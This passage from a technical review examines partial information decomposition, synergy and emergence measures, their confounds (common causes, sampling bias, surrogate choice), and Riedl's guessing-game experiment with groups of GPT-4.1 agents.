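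$I_{\min}$ gives the same value. Whatever the next pair of choices is, each agent's present choice cuts the four possibilities to two, which provides 1 bit of information. The smaller of the two agents' amounts is therefore 1 bit for every outcome, and so is the average.

Both definitions compare only how much information the agents have, not what it is about. A's bit is about A's next choice and B's bit is about B's, but the definitions count them as the same bit because the amounts are equal. This is a version of an early criticism of $I_{\min}$. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that $I_{\min}$ does not fully capture redundancy, and Liardi and colleagues credit the same work with the observation that $I_{\min}$ assigns two independent bits 1 bit of redundancy about a target that copies them.

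The result can also be defended. Suppose the agents choose 00. A's choice rules out 10 and 11, and B's rules out 01 and 11. Both rule out 11, so their information overlaps in one sense if we treat the outcome as a single variable with four values.

Parity gives a further reason to accept the synergy. When both agents repeat their choices, the parity of those choices also persists. Neither agent's current choice predicts the next parity on its own, but the two together determine it, so under any reasonable definition they have 1 bit of synergy about it. The next parity is a summary of the next choices. If synergy about a target can never be less than synergy about a summary of it, the current choices must also have at least 1 bit of synergy about the next choices. The proof that a positive $\Psi$ implies emergence relies on this condition about summaries.

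The practical criterion therefore has the same problem. If $V$ is the parity, $\Psi$ is +1 bit both for two agents that never interact and for the pair whose members had to coordinate their choices. The problem also occurs with macro signals less unusual than parity. If ten agents each repeat their own random first choice and $V$ is the number of agents that choose 1, $\Psi$ is +1.94 bits.

In the following table, every value is in bits, and $V$ is the parity.

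| Two agents | Information about the next round | Whole-minus-sum | Synergy (MMI or $I_{\min}$) | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their parity and are otherwise random | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B repeats A's last choice, A is random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A plays the XOR of both last choices, B is random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both hold the same lasting bit | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each repeats its own last choice | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

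Emergence in this theory therefore means only that members do not predict the future one at a time; they need not affect one another. To use the tests as evidence of organization, an observer needs a baseline in which each agent keeps its own dynamics but has no connection to the others. Combining A's record from one run with B's record from another can provide this baseline. For the agents that repeat themselves, the real and artificial pairs both have 1 bit of synergy, so the difference is zero. For the agents that keep their parity, the real pair has 1 bit and the artificial pair has none, so the difference is 1 bit.

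Shuffling each agent's choices in time to get a baseline would remove both the agents' tendency to repeat their own choices and any connection between them. The baseline would fall to zero, and the observer would wrongly attribute the whole bit of information to organization.

Imperfect repetition also causes this error. If each agent repeats its last choice nine times in ten, the pair still has 0.53 bits of apparent synergy, and many real agents are at least this consistent.

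The whole-minus-sum measure avoids the error because it subtracts what each agent predicts about itself, which leaves 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The 16-part decomposition still makes the error if we calculate its parts with the minimum rule. For two independent agents, it then assigns 2 bits to synergy that stays synergy and −1 bit to each of four other parts.

### The argument for a common standard

Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence in AI should rest on PID. Researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" to describe interactions between the components of a neural network, teams of agents that outperform a single agent, and people and AIs that do better together than either does alone. Without a shared criterion, these claims are hard to compare or dispute.

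For a group to count as emergent, Riedl and Rosas require synergy about outcomes that matter for the task. Better performance alone is not enough, because a team can beat its average member through unique information, when one member is excellent, or through redundancy, when several members notice the same thing and correct one another's slips. Researchers can test for the required synergy, so a claim of emergence can be shown to be false.

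Two of their three cases are Riedl's experiment with groups of language models and a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different parts of a text. In the attention-head study, synergy was highest in the middle layers, and switching off synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones. The switching-off result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened.

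In the third case, Riedl and Rosas try to rule out unique information and redundancy instead of calculating synergy directly. They reanalyse results from Riedl and Weidmann, who compared how well people answered questions alone and with an AI. People did better with the AI even on questions that it could not answer by itself, so Riedl and Rosas infer that the improvement did not come from unique information from the AI. On hard questions, people working alone also had little information, so there could be little redundancy. They conclude that most of what remains is synergy.

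An AI that cannot answer a question may still give a useful fact or rule out a wrong answer, so its failure does not by itself show that its output carried no information. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy if the AI only prompts people to use knowledge they already had. This follows from the definition, since the knowledge affects the result only when the people and the AI are both present. But it means that a person and an AI can count as emergent when the AI just reminds the person to check the units.

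The framework makes testable predictions. For example, a neural network sometimes memorizes its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns the general rule. Riedl and Rosas predict that the O-information of the network's internal activity will change from positive to negative as it learns the rule. The prediction would be wrong if the O-information drifted smoothly instead.

### Objections to the decomposition

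No definition of PID can have all the properties that researchers want, as the pair of agents that repeat themselves illustrates. One of these properties is that independent sources have no redundancy about a target that copies them, which implies that the pair has no synergy. Another is that sources never have less synergy about a full target than about a summary of it, which implies that the pair has at least 1 bit of synergy.

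In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) study a definition that gives each of these agents 1 bit of unique information, and therefore has to abandon the rule about summaries. They also prove that this definition cannot extend to more than two sources under Williams and Beer's scheme without making some parts negative. Riedl and Rosas accept that the requirements conflict, but reply that no measure is best for every purpose and that researchers should choose one to suit their data and question. That is reasonable advice for using a tool, but it weakens the case for PID as a common standard, because two researchers who choose different measures can disagree about whether a group is emergent.

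The requirements do not always settle which measure to use. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus among researchers. For example, suppose two agents each succeed half the time, independently, and the target is whether both succeed. MMI gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Another measure, which Riedl and Rosas describe in their appendix, gives 0.31 bits. It counts only what someone could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either agent's result.

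Riedl and Rosas respond that many of the measures agree in practice, and recommend reporting a second measure from a different family that could disagree with the first. Their example with groups of language models falls short of this advice because it uses MMI and $I_{\min}$, which have the same error for agents that repeat themselves. Agreement between the two therefore does not rule out that error.

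An observer can also report a range instead of choosing a measure. If no part is negative and redundancy cannot exceed what either source carries, then

$$\max\{0,\; I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y)\} \;\le\; \text{Syn} \;\le\; I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \max_i I(X_i;Y)$$

Both limits on synergy are 1 bit for the pair that keeps its parity, so all such measures agree. The limits are 0.19 and 0.50 bits for the agents that must both succeed, and 0 and 1 bit for the agents that repeat themselves. In the last case, we cannot tell from the data alone whether the agents have any synergy.

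PID is also impractical for all but small groups. The number of parts rises from four for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five, and about 7.8 million for six. Williams and Beer put it above $5 \times 10^{22}$ for eight. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. They suggest calculating only the parts of interest, using coarser decompositions, averaging over small subsets, or using summaries such as O-information. All of these lose information. For example, averages over pairs miss any pattern that needs three agents, and O-information cannot show redundancy and synergy that cancel each other out. For large groups, then, PID mainly helps researchers interpret simpler measures, which Riedl and Rosas regard as a legitimate use.

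The results also depend on how the observer divides the system into parts. Suppose we describe the parity-preserving pair using two variables, A's choice and whether the agents match. These contain the same information as the agents' two choices. But the part that records whether they match now persists on its own, so the synergy is zero, and $\Psi$ falls from +1 to 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Rosas and colleagues state that emergence is always relative to a choice of parts.

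The choice of target matters just as much. If two independent agents each succeed half the time, MMI gives 0.50 bits of synergy about whether both succeed, but 1 bit about whether exactly one does. Riedl and Rosas answer that researchers should justify the parts, the target and the time interval on theoretical grounds, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. The parts are easier to justify in a group of agents than in a neural network, where a part could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, but the target is no easier to justify.

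Finally, there are other accounts of emergence. Barnett and Seth (2023) proposed dynamical independence, which requires that a macro signal be self-contained. In its simplest form, once the observer knows the present value of $V$, the members' states should not improve the prediction of its next value:

$$I(V_{t+1};X_t \mid V_t) = 0$$

This quantity is a transfer entropy from the group to its macro signal. The smaller it is, the less the group's past helps predict the signal's future once the signal's own past is known.

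The two accounts can disagree. The common choice of the ten copying agents is dynamically independent, because its present value already determines its next one, yet its $\Psi$ is −9 bits. If three agents instead choose at random in every round, except that they keep their joint parity whenever agent A has just chosen 0, $\Psi$ is +0.19 bits, so the parity is emergent by Rosas and colleagues' definition. It is not dynamically independent, because A's choice gives 0.31 bits of information about the next parity beyond what the current parity gives.

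Riedl and Rosas consider such accounts complementary to PID. In their view, these accounts find macro signals that an observer can study without tracking the members, while PID shows whether the information in those signals is unique, redundant or synergistic. An analysis that used dynamical independence instead of PID would still need a baseline, because the parity of two agents that repeat their own choices is also dynamically independent, as is the choice of either agent alone.

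## Shared causes, sampling error and the tests against them

Agents that never interact can still score above zero on the measures described so far. One reason is a common cause, an outside influence that affects several agents at once. Another is chance, because a short record of independent agents nearly always contains some coincidences. Experiments with AI agents are prone to both problems, because the agents often share prompts, feedback and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and an experiment may last only a few dozen rounds.

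### Two copies with the same prompt

Suppose a coin toss in each round sets one bit of a prompt, and two copies of a language model both receive it. Each copy independently follows the bit nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. They match if both follow the bit or both go against it, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Each choice has 1 bit of entropy, so

$$I(A;B) = 1 + 0.82\log_2 0.82 + 0.18\log_2 0.18 = 0.32 \text{ bits}$$

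Conditioning on the prompt bit brings this to zero, as with the public coin in the first section. The false impression of organization grows with the size of the group. Ten such copies have a total correlation of 4.3 bits, almost half the maximum of 9, and conditioning on the prompt bit also brings that to zero.

Now suppose the prompt bit is always 1. Each copy chooses 1 nine times in ten, and the two still match in 82% of rounds, but the mutual information between their choices is zero. Shared weights make copies respond alike, but their choices become dependent only if something they both respond to varies, such as a prompt, a question, the group's feedback or the date. This variation can also come from pooling runs. If an observer pools runs that had different prompts, the prompt varies in the pooled record even though it was fixed within each run.

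### Errors that different models share

Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

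Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

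The random baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. A badly worded question can lead students who have never met to the same mistake, so similar training need not explain all of the excess agreement. An observer testing whether agents interact would count both similar training and bad wording as common causes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors would correlate even if the forecasts did not. If half the events happen, and two forecasters pick their probabilities independently at random with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors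 correlate at 0.86. Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not would avoid this artefact.

### Transfer entropy and its failures

Timing seems to offer a way to distinguish influence from a common cause, since influence takes time. Transfer entropy, which the first section introduced with one round of history, measures what one agent's past adds to predictions of another's next choice once the second agent's own past is known. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use the whole past:

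$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_t;\, X_{0:t} \mid Y_{0:t})$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is everything $X$ did before round $t$. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) describes transfer entropy as the main way to estimate directed information flow from samples. It notes that for linear processes with Gaussian noise, transfer entropy is equivalent to Granger causality, an older test of whether one series helps predict another.

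Transfer entropy is misleading when a common driver reaches the agents at different times, like the server in the first section that sent the same digits to A and then to B. If the random prompt bit reaches copy A in one round and copy B in the next, the transfer entropy is 0.32 bits from A to B and zero from B to A, even though the copies have no contact with each other.

The remedy is the same as for the server, to condition on the driver's past as well. James and colleagues call the result causation entropy:

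$$C_{X \to Y \mid (Y,Z)} = I(Y_t;\, X_{0:t} \mid Y_{0:t}, Z_{0:t})$$

Using the prompt bits as $Z$ removes the false reading of 0.32 bits. Causation entropy also identifies indirect influence. If $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$, the transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is positive, but the causation entropy is zero. The observer must still condition on the right rounds. In the delayed example, conditioning only on the bit that A receives when B makes its choice would leave the full 0.32 bits.

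James and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even without hidden influences. Suppose $X$ chooses 0 or 1 at random in every round, and $Y$ plays the XOR of both agents' last choices:

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit, which is all the information in $Y$'s next choice. The observer gets this bit only by knowing both $X$'s past and $Y$'s past, since neither alone provides any information about the choice. James and colleagues argue that the observer cannot attribute the bit to $X$, because it is synergy between the two pasts.

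In their other example, $X$ and $Y$ both choose at random and a third agent, $Z$, plays the XOR of their last choices. The transfer entropy from each of them to $Z$ is zero, although together they determine its choice. The causation entropy from each is 1 bit, and adding the two would give 2 bits of influence on an agent whose choice has only 1 bit of entropy.

The two-agent case does not mislead an observer who only wants to know whether agents interact, because $X$ does affect $Y$ and the dispute is about whether to call the effect a transfer. The three-agent case is more serious because a map of the group with a line wherever transfer entropy is positive would show three unconnected agents. James and colleagues recommend testing for such joint effects before drawing a network of pairs.

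A later variant, intrinsic transfer entropy, leaves out the synergistic part. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) compares it with ordinary transfer entropy to find out whether a system has synergistic effects. Intrinsic transfer entropy is zero for the XOR pair, but it is still 0.32 bits for the copies that receive the prompt at different times, because it does not correct for common causes.

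### Short records

The examples so far assume that the observer knows the true probabilities. In practice, the observer has to estimate them from how often each outcome occurred. Putting these frequencies directly into the formula gives the plug-in estimate, which for mutual information is too high on average.

Suppose two agents independently toss fair coins for only two rounds. There is a one-in-four chance that both agents get a different result in the second round from the first. Each agent's results then perfectly predict the other's, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero.

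A standard approximation gives the size of the error for longer records. Random fluctuations make a variable look more predictable than it is, so the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low. For a variable with $a$ possible states and a record of $N$ independent rounds, it is too low by about $(a-1)/2N$ nats. Mutual information is the sum of two entropies minus the joint entropy, and the joint entropy has the largest error because a pair has $ab$ possible states. The estimate of mutual information is therefore too high by about

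$$\frac{(ab-1) - (a-1) - (b-1)}{2N} = \frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

With 20 rounds, this is 0.04 bits for two agents with two options each and 0.32 bits for two agents with four options each. On average, the second pair would seem as dependent as the two copies that follow the same prompt bit.

Conditioning increases the error because it divides the record into smaller parts. If the conditioning variable has $c$ states, the bias is about $c$ times as large. For transfer entropy between two agents with two options each, over 20 rounds, the approximation gives a bias of 0.07 bits with one round of history and 0.43 bits with two. With three rounds it gives 2.0 bits, which is impossible because the next choice has at most 1 bit of entropy. The record is then too short both for the approximation to hold and for transfer entropy to be measured.

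Measures of a whole group need even more data. Ten independent agents with two options each have 1,024 possible joint outcomes, but at most 20 of them can occur in 20 rounds. The estimated joint entropy therefore cannot exceed $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, though the true value is 10 bits. The estimated total correlation is about 5.3 bits, which is higher than the true value for ten copies that follow the same prompt.

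Bias-corrected estimators reduce this error. The Miller–Madow correction uses the number of states that occurred to approximate the bias of each entropy, then adds it back. Another method, based on the Jeffreys prior, adds half an observation to every possible outcome before calculating the frequencies, so no outcome has an estimated probability of zero. Riedl uses both methods for his language-model groups.

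Neither correction is always reliable. Suppose two agents match in all 20 rounds, choosing each option ten times. The plug-in estimate is 1 bit, which is correct if they always match. Because only two of the four possible pairs occurred, the Miller–Madow correction raises the estimate to 1.04 bits, more than two options allow. Adding half an observation to each possible pair instead lowers it to 0.73 bits. Riedl and Rosas warn that errors compound in estimates of synergy, because synergy is the difference between large estimated quantities.

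Individual estimates still vary around the average after it has been corrected. With 20 rounds and two options, the plug-in estimate exceeds about 0.14 bits for 5% of independent pairs. That value can serve as a threshold for testing a single pair, but it is much too low for testing the many pairs in a large group.

### Hundreds of thousands of pairs

A group of 1,200 agents has 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. If all the agents are independent, a test with a 5% error rate flags about 36,000 pairs by chance. If 1,000 pairs are coupled and the test finds all of them, they make up less than 3% of the pairs it flags.

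The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests stays below 5%. With 719,400 pairs, a pair passes only if its result would occur by chance less than 7 times in 100 million. No pair can pass with 20 rounds, because even the strongest possible result, in which two agents match in every round or differ in every round, occurs about twice in a million records when both agents toss fair coins. Among 719,400 pairs of such agents, one or two would be expected to produce this result by luck.

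More rounds solve this problem. A pair that always matches can pass the corrected test after 25 rounds. The two copies that match 82% of the time need about 70 rounds to have a 50% chance of passing.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. It finds more of the real connections, but the observer has to accept that some of the flagged pairs are coincidences, without knowing which.

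Both corrections deal only with chance. If all 1,200 agents follow the same prompt bit and the record is long enough, all 719,400 pairs can pass. The result is correct because the agents' choices are dependent, but it is not evidence that any of them interact.

### Behaviour that changes over time

Most estimates treat all rounds as samples from the same distribution. Suppose that two independent agents each choose 1 in 10% of rounds during the first half of a game and in 90% during the second half. Their estimated mutual information over a long game is 0.32 bits, the same as for the copies with a random prompt bit. The half of the game affects both agents' choices, as the prompt bit affected both copies. Any two agents that learn at the same time can produce this effect.

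Riedl subtracts a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses before some of his analyses. This removes steady drift but not a sudden change like the one in the example. He therefore also uses a functional baseline, in which simulated agents follow a fixed search rule and do not try to coordinate. This baseline accounts for any pattern that the rule produces, but real agents may follow a different rule.

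Agents that keep the same choice for several rounds cause a further error. If two independent agents each make a new random choice only every five rounds, a 20-round record contains four independent observations, and the average plug-in estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.24 bits. A correction that uses 20 as the number of rounds removes only a small part of this error.

### Turning text into variables

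A guess in a number game is easy to turn into a variable, but most language agents write messages. If an observer treats every different message as a separate state, the estimate of mutual information can be high even when the messages are unrelated. Suppose two agents each write one message per round for 20 rounds and never repeat themselves. Each message then identifies its round, and therefore the other agent's message. The plug-in estimate is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, regardless of what they wrote.

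Researchers usually reduce this bias by sorting outputs into a few categories. Riedl divides numerical guesses into high and low, which keeps the bias small. He acknowledges that two categories may hide differences in the agents' roles and create apparent synergy at the cut-off, so he repeats the analysis with three. For text, an observer might record only whether each message agrees with a proposal. Two agents who copy each other's arguments but reach opposite conclusions half the time could then seem independent.

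If another language model assigns the categories, it can become a common cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own mistakes. It therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. If an observer used such a model to record whether each agent was right, the resulting variables would partly reflect that model's errors.

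*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model instead of categories. The model calculates the probability of a speaker's next message twice, once with access to the other speaker's recent messages and once with those messages hidden. The average improvement in prediction is the semantic transfer entropy, measured in bits per token (a word or part of a word). The model has already learned from other text which words tend to follow which, so the observer does not have to estimate this from one conversation.

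In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, semantic transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the opposite direction.

The estimates depend on which model makes the predictions. For one set of artificial conversations between a flexible speaker and a rigid one, three models gave averages of 0.51, 0.39 and 0.44 bits per token from the flexible speaker to the rigid one. All three gave lower values in the other direction. Goodall and colleagues therefore recommend using the same model throughout a study and not comparing absolute values between models.

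The artificial conversations also show why positive semantic transfer entropy is not evidence of two interacting agents. A single model, GPT-5-nano, wrote each complete dialogue in response to one request, yet the average for every combination of speakers was between 0.45 and 0.54 bits per token. These positive values are reasonable as a description of the text, because the model wrote each line after the earlier ones and could take them into account.

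Goodall and colleagues write that their measure can be read as causal influence only if the conversation's statistics stay constant over time, no unrecorded factor such as topic or background affects both speakers, and the language model captures the relevant dependencies. Natural conversations often change topic, and agents with the same weights and instructions share a great deal of background.

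Other recent methods train a neural network to make the estimate. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* describes a series of them, from the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) to TREET, which treats estimating transfer entropy as predicting the next item in a sequence and uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These estimators can handle variables with too many states to count. Their results depend on how well the network has learned, and if it memorizes a short record, the estimate can show dependence that does not exist.

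### Surrogate data

Formulas for bias rely on assumptions that real agents break, so observers often measure the bias instead. They make many shuffled copies of the record, called surrogate data. The shuffling destroys one kind of dependence and keeps the rest. If the real record scores higher than nearly all of its surrogates, that dependence probably contributed to the score.

With $B$ surrogates, the p-value, which is the estimated probability of scoring this high without the destroyed dependence, is

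$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of surrogates that score at least as high}}{1 + B}$$

Riedl uses 200 surrogates in his main analyses, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Testing every pair among 1,200 agents with the Bonferroni correction would take more than 14 million surrogates per pair.

What a positive result means depends on what the surrogates preserve:

| How the observer makes the surrogates | What they preserve | What can still produce a positive result without interaction |
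|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each agent's rounds separately | How often each agent makes each choice | Individual habits, common causes |
| Shift each agent's record by a different number of rounds | The order of each agent's own choices | Common causes, including shared trends |
| Swap the agents' identities within each round | The set of choices in each round | Stable differences between agents |
| Shuffle blocks of rounds, in the same way for all agents | Choices within the same round and short sequences | Habits that last longer than a block |
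| Combine agents from different runs that had the same inputs | Each agent's habits and its response to the inputs | Unrecorded inputs that differed between runs |

Time shifts work well for agents with strong rhythms. The two alternating agents in the first section have 1 bit of mutual information in the real record and in every shifted version, so the test correctly finds nothing unusual. However, a shift also breaks the agents' connection to a common cause. The two copies with the same random prompt bit score 0.32 bits in the real record and about zero in the shifted ones, so a long enough record gives a positive result. Short records also offer few shifts. Moving the end of a 20-round record to the beginning gives only 19 different ways to shift one agent against another, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

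Swapping identities tests whether it matters which agent made which choice. Suppose one agent tends to guess low and another high. Swapping them destroys these tendencies but leaves the group's total in every round unchanged. A difference between the real data and the surrogates is evidence of stable individual behaviour, which could be a division of labour or two habits that the agents would have had on their own. The test cannot detect coordination that shows only in the group's total, because the surrogates have the same totals.

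Block shuffles cut the record into short blocks and rearrange them, keeping all the agents' choices from the same round together. Riedl uses blocks of two rounds, which preserves only some of each agent's habits. Take two independent agents that each repeat their last choice nine times in ten. Their apparent synergy is 0.53 bits, as the previous section showed. After shuffling blocks of two, only half of the pairs of consecutive rounds were also consecutive in the original record, and the apparent synergy falls to 0.14 bits. An observer who subtracts this baseline would wrongly attribute the remaining 0.39 bits to organization.

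The last row of the table is the baseline from the previous section, restricted to runs with the same inputs to control for common causes. If the two copies receive the same sequence of prompt bits in every run, a pair combined from different runs also has 0.32 bits of mutual information, so the difference from the real pair is correctly zero. This method is harder to use when agents receive feedback on what the group did, because two runs rarely produce the same feedback.

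Goodall and colleagues used a related baseline for student essays. They measured how much two premises help predict the claim they support, then repeated the measurement with premises from other essays. Redundancy between the premises averaged 0.63 bits per token in the real arguments and 0.12 in the mismatched ones. Premises from another essay are probably about another topic, so the difference may come from the shared topic as much as from the argument.

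Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to state what their surrogates preserve and destroy, and to rule out shared cues, habits and sampling bias before claiming synergy. The choice of surrogate can change the conclusion. For some of Riedl's groups, results were significant against one baseline but not another.

### Conditioning on known inputs

An observer with a log of the agents' prompts and feedback can condition on it instead of constructing surrogates that preserve it. In the example of the two copies, this removes all 0.32 bits of false dependence. But each additional input divides the record into smaller samples, which increases the bias. With a prompt that has eight versions, the bias for two agents with two options each over 20 rounds is about 0.29 bits, nearly as large as the false dependence.

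Conditioning on something that the agents themselves affect can also create dependence, as the referee's announcement did in the first section. Suppose two agents, A and B, choose 0 or 1 independently and at random, and the group's feedback says only whether both chose 1. The agents ignore the feedback and repeat their choices in the next round. The repeated choices are independent, but they have 0.19 bits of mutual information given the feedback. If we know that the agents did not both choose 1, learning that A chose 1 tells us that B chose 0. Conditioning on each agent's own previous choice as well brings the value back to zero.

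Conditioning on shared weights has no effect, because they are the same in every round. The observer can instead condition on the inputs that agents respond to alike because of those weights, but only if the log includes them. An agent's response may depend on a detail of the prompt that nobody recorded as a variable.

### Intervention

The most direct test for influence is to change what one agent does and see whether another agent responds. Suppose the observer replaces A's choice in each round with a private coin toss. If A and B matched only because they followed the same prompt, their mutual information falls from 0.32 bits to zero, whereas if B was copying A, it continues to copy the replacement choices. Unlike conditioning, this works even if the observer does not know the common causes, because a coin toss cannot depend on them.

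Intervention still requires careful measurement. In the XOR example of James and colleagues, $Y$ chooses 1 half the time whether $X$ is forced to choose 1 or 0, so an observer will miss the effect of $X$ unless they also take $Y$'s previous choice into account. James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's intervention-based measure of information flow also fails to separate the effects of single agents from joint ones. Sampling error remains too, because an estimate from 20 forced rounds still rests on a small sample.

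The effects of an intervention can also spread between agents. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that studying groups of language agents requires methods for establishing cause and effect, because the agents both react to one another and bring knowledge and social expectations from their training. They add that these methods are much harder to apply when agents are connected. If the observer changes A's message and B responds, the effect may have reached B through a third agent. Blocking the other routes would show whether A affected B directly, but it would also change the group the observer wanted to study.

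Riedl randomly assigned different prompts to his groups, so he can conclude that the prompts caused the differences in the groups' statistics. This randomization does not show that the agents influenced one another, because each agent might have responded to its prompt independently.

In his game, the agents exchange no messages, and one agent's guess can affect another's only through the group's feedback. An experimenter could therefore replay feedback recorded from an earlier group instead of calculating it from the current guesses. The agents would still share feedback, but none of them could affect it. Any synergy that disappeared would have depended on the agents' ability to respond to one another's guesses, unless the replayed feedback changed their behaviour in some other way, for example by contradicting what they had learned from their earlier guesses.

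## A guessing-game experiment with language-model groups

Riedl released his study in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. He concludes that changing the prompt can turn a group of language models from an aggregate into a "higher-order" collective. His data show that prompts change a group's statistics, but groups given the prompt he credits with producing a collective show the weakest signs of synergy on most of his tests.

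### The game

Ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. The guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round, every agent gets the same feedback about the sum, "too high" or "too low", and the game ends when the sum is right. The agents exchange no messages and do not know what the others guessed or how many others there are. Each agent's prompt lists only its own earlier guesses and the feedback. Goldstone and colleagues had used a similar game with human players.

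Riedl uses a hidden number of 55 to explain the difficulty. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all guess 6, the sum is 60, which is too high. Identical agents can only reach multiples of ten, so they will swing between 5 and 6 forever. The group can reach 55 only if some agents guess differently from others, for example if five guess 5 and five guess 6.

Copies of one language model can respond differently because they choose words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. In pilot runs, each extra unit of temperature raised the odds of success by about 50%, and smaller groups did better. Riedl set the temperature to 1 and used groups of ten because the game seemed hardest at that size.

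He assigned 200 groups at random to each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback has left open. The persona prompt adds a short biography, such as that of a quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 of these, and each group received ten. The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the biography and also asks the agent to think about what the others might guess and to adjust its own guess to complement the group. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think.)

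Every group given this last instruction also had biographies, so the experiment cannot isolate the instruction's effect. The instruction explicitly asks for complementary roles, so agents that take different roles may just be following the prompt.

### From guesses to variables

Riedl measures each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the hidden number. With ten agents and a hidden number of 55, the share is 5.5, so a guess of 8 has a deviation of +2.5. The ten deviations add up to the group's error, which is the sum of the guesses minus the hidden number, and Riedl uses this error as his main macro signal, $V$. For most analyses, he removes each agent's straight-line trend and then sorts the values of every variable into two bins, high and low.

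He applies two of the emergence tests described earlier. The practical criterion, $\Psi$, compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the agents, taken one at a time, predict it. Emergence capacity is the median, across pairs of agents, of the synergy each pair has about its next guesses.

Two further measures use three agents at a time:

$$I_3 = I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

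$$G_3 = I_3 - \max_{\text{pairs}} I(\text{pair}_t;V_{t+1})$$

$I_3$ is the information that three agents' guesses carry about the group's next error. It is different from the interaction information of three variables, which has similar notation. $G_3$ is the part of $I_3$ that the most informative pair among the three does not provide.

Ten identical agents that alternate between guessing 5 and 6 have an $I_3$ of 1 bit, because any one agent's guess is enough to predict whether the next sum will be too high or too low. Their $G_3$ is zero, because a third agent's guess adds no information to a pair's. A group that never reaches the target can therefore have a high $I_3$ with a $G_3$ of zero.

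$G_3$ can also be positive when agents never interact. Suppose three agents each start high or low at random and stay there, and $V$ is high when at least two of them are high. The three together determine the next value of $V$, so $I_3$ is 1 bit. Any two of them provide 0.5 bits about it, because they determine it only when they agree, which happens half the time. $G_3$ is therefore 0.5 bits. The third agent adds information because its guess is part of the total, as is every agent's guess in Riedl's game.

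### Signs of emergence under all three prompts

Riedl makes surrogates of each group by shuffling blocks of rounds, and subtracts the surrogates' median score from the group's. He then tests whether these corrected scores tend to be above zero in each condition. By the practical criterion, they tended to be above zero under all three prompts.

The table gives p-values for this test, except in the third row, which gives the share of groups that individually scored above their surrogates at the 5% level.

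| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, two bins | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Practical criterion, three bins | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Emergence capacity, two bins (share of groups) | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Emergence capacity, three bins | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |

The evidence is weakest under the theory-of-mind prompt in every row. For emergence capacity with two bins, there was only marginal evidence that the corrected scores in that condition were above zero (p = 0.099). With three bins, the scores did not tend to be above zero, although a test that combined the individual groups' p-values was significant (p = 0.004).

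In checks that used only the early rounds, the practical criterion gave the lowest p-values under the theory-of-mind prompt. With data up to round 15, the combined p-value was 0.0004 under that prompt, 0.001 under the plain prompt and 0.059 under the persona prompt. With data up to round 10, the result was significant only under the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.028).

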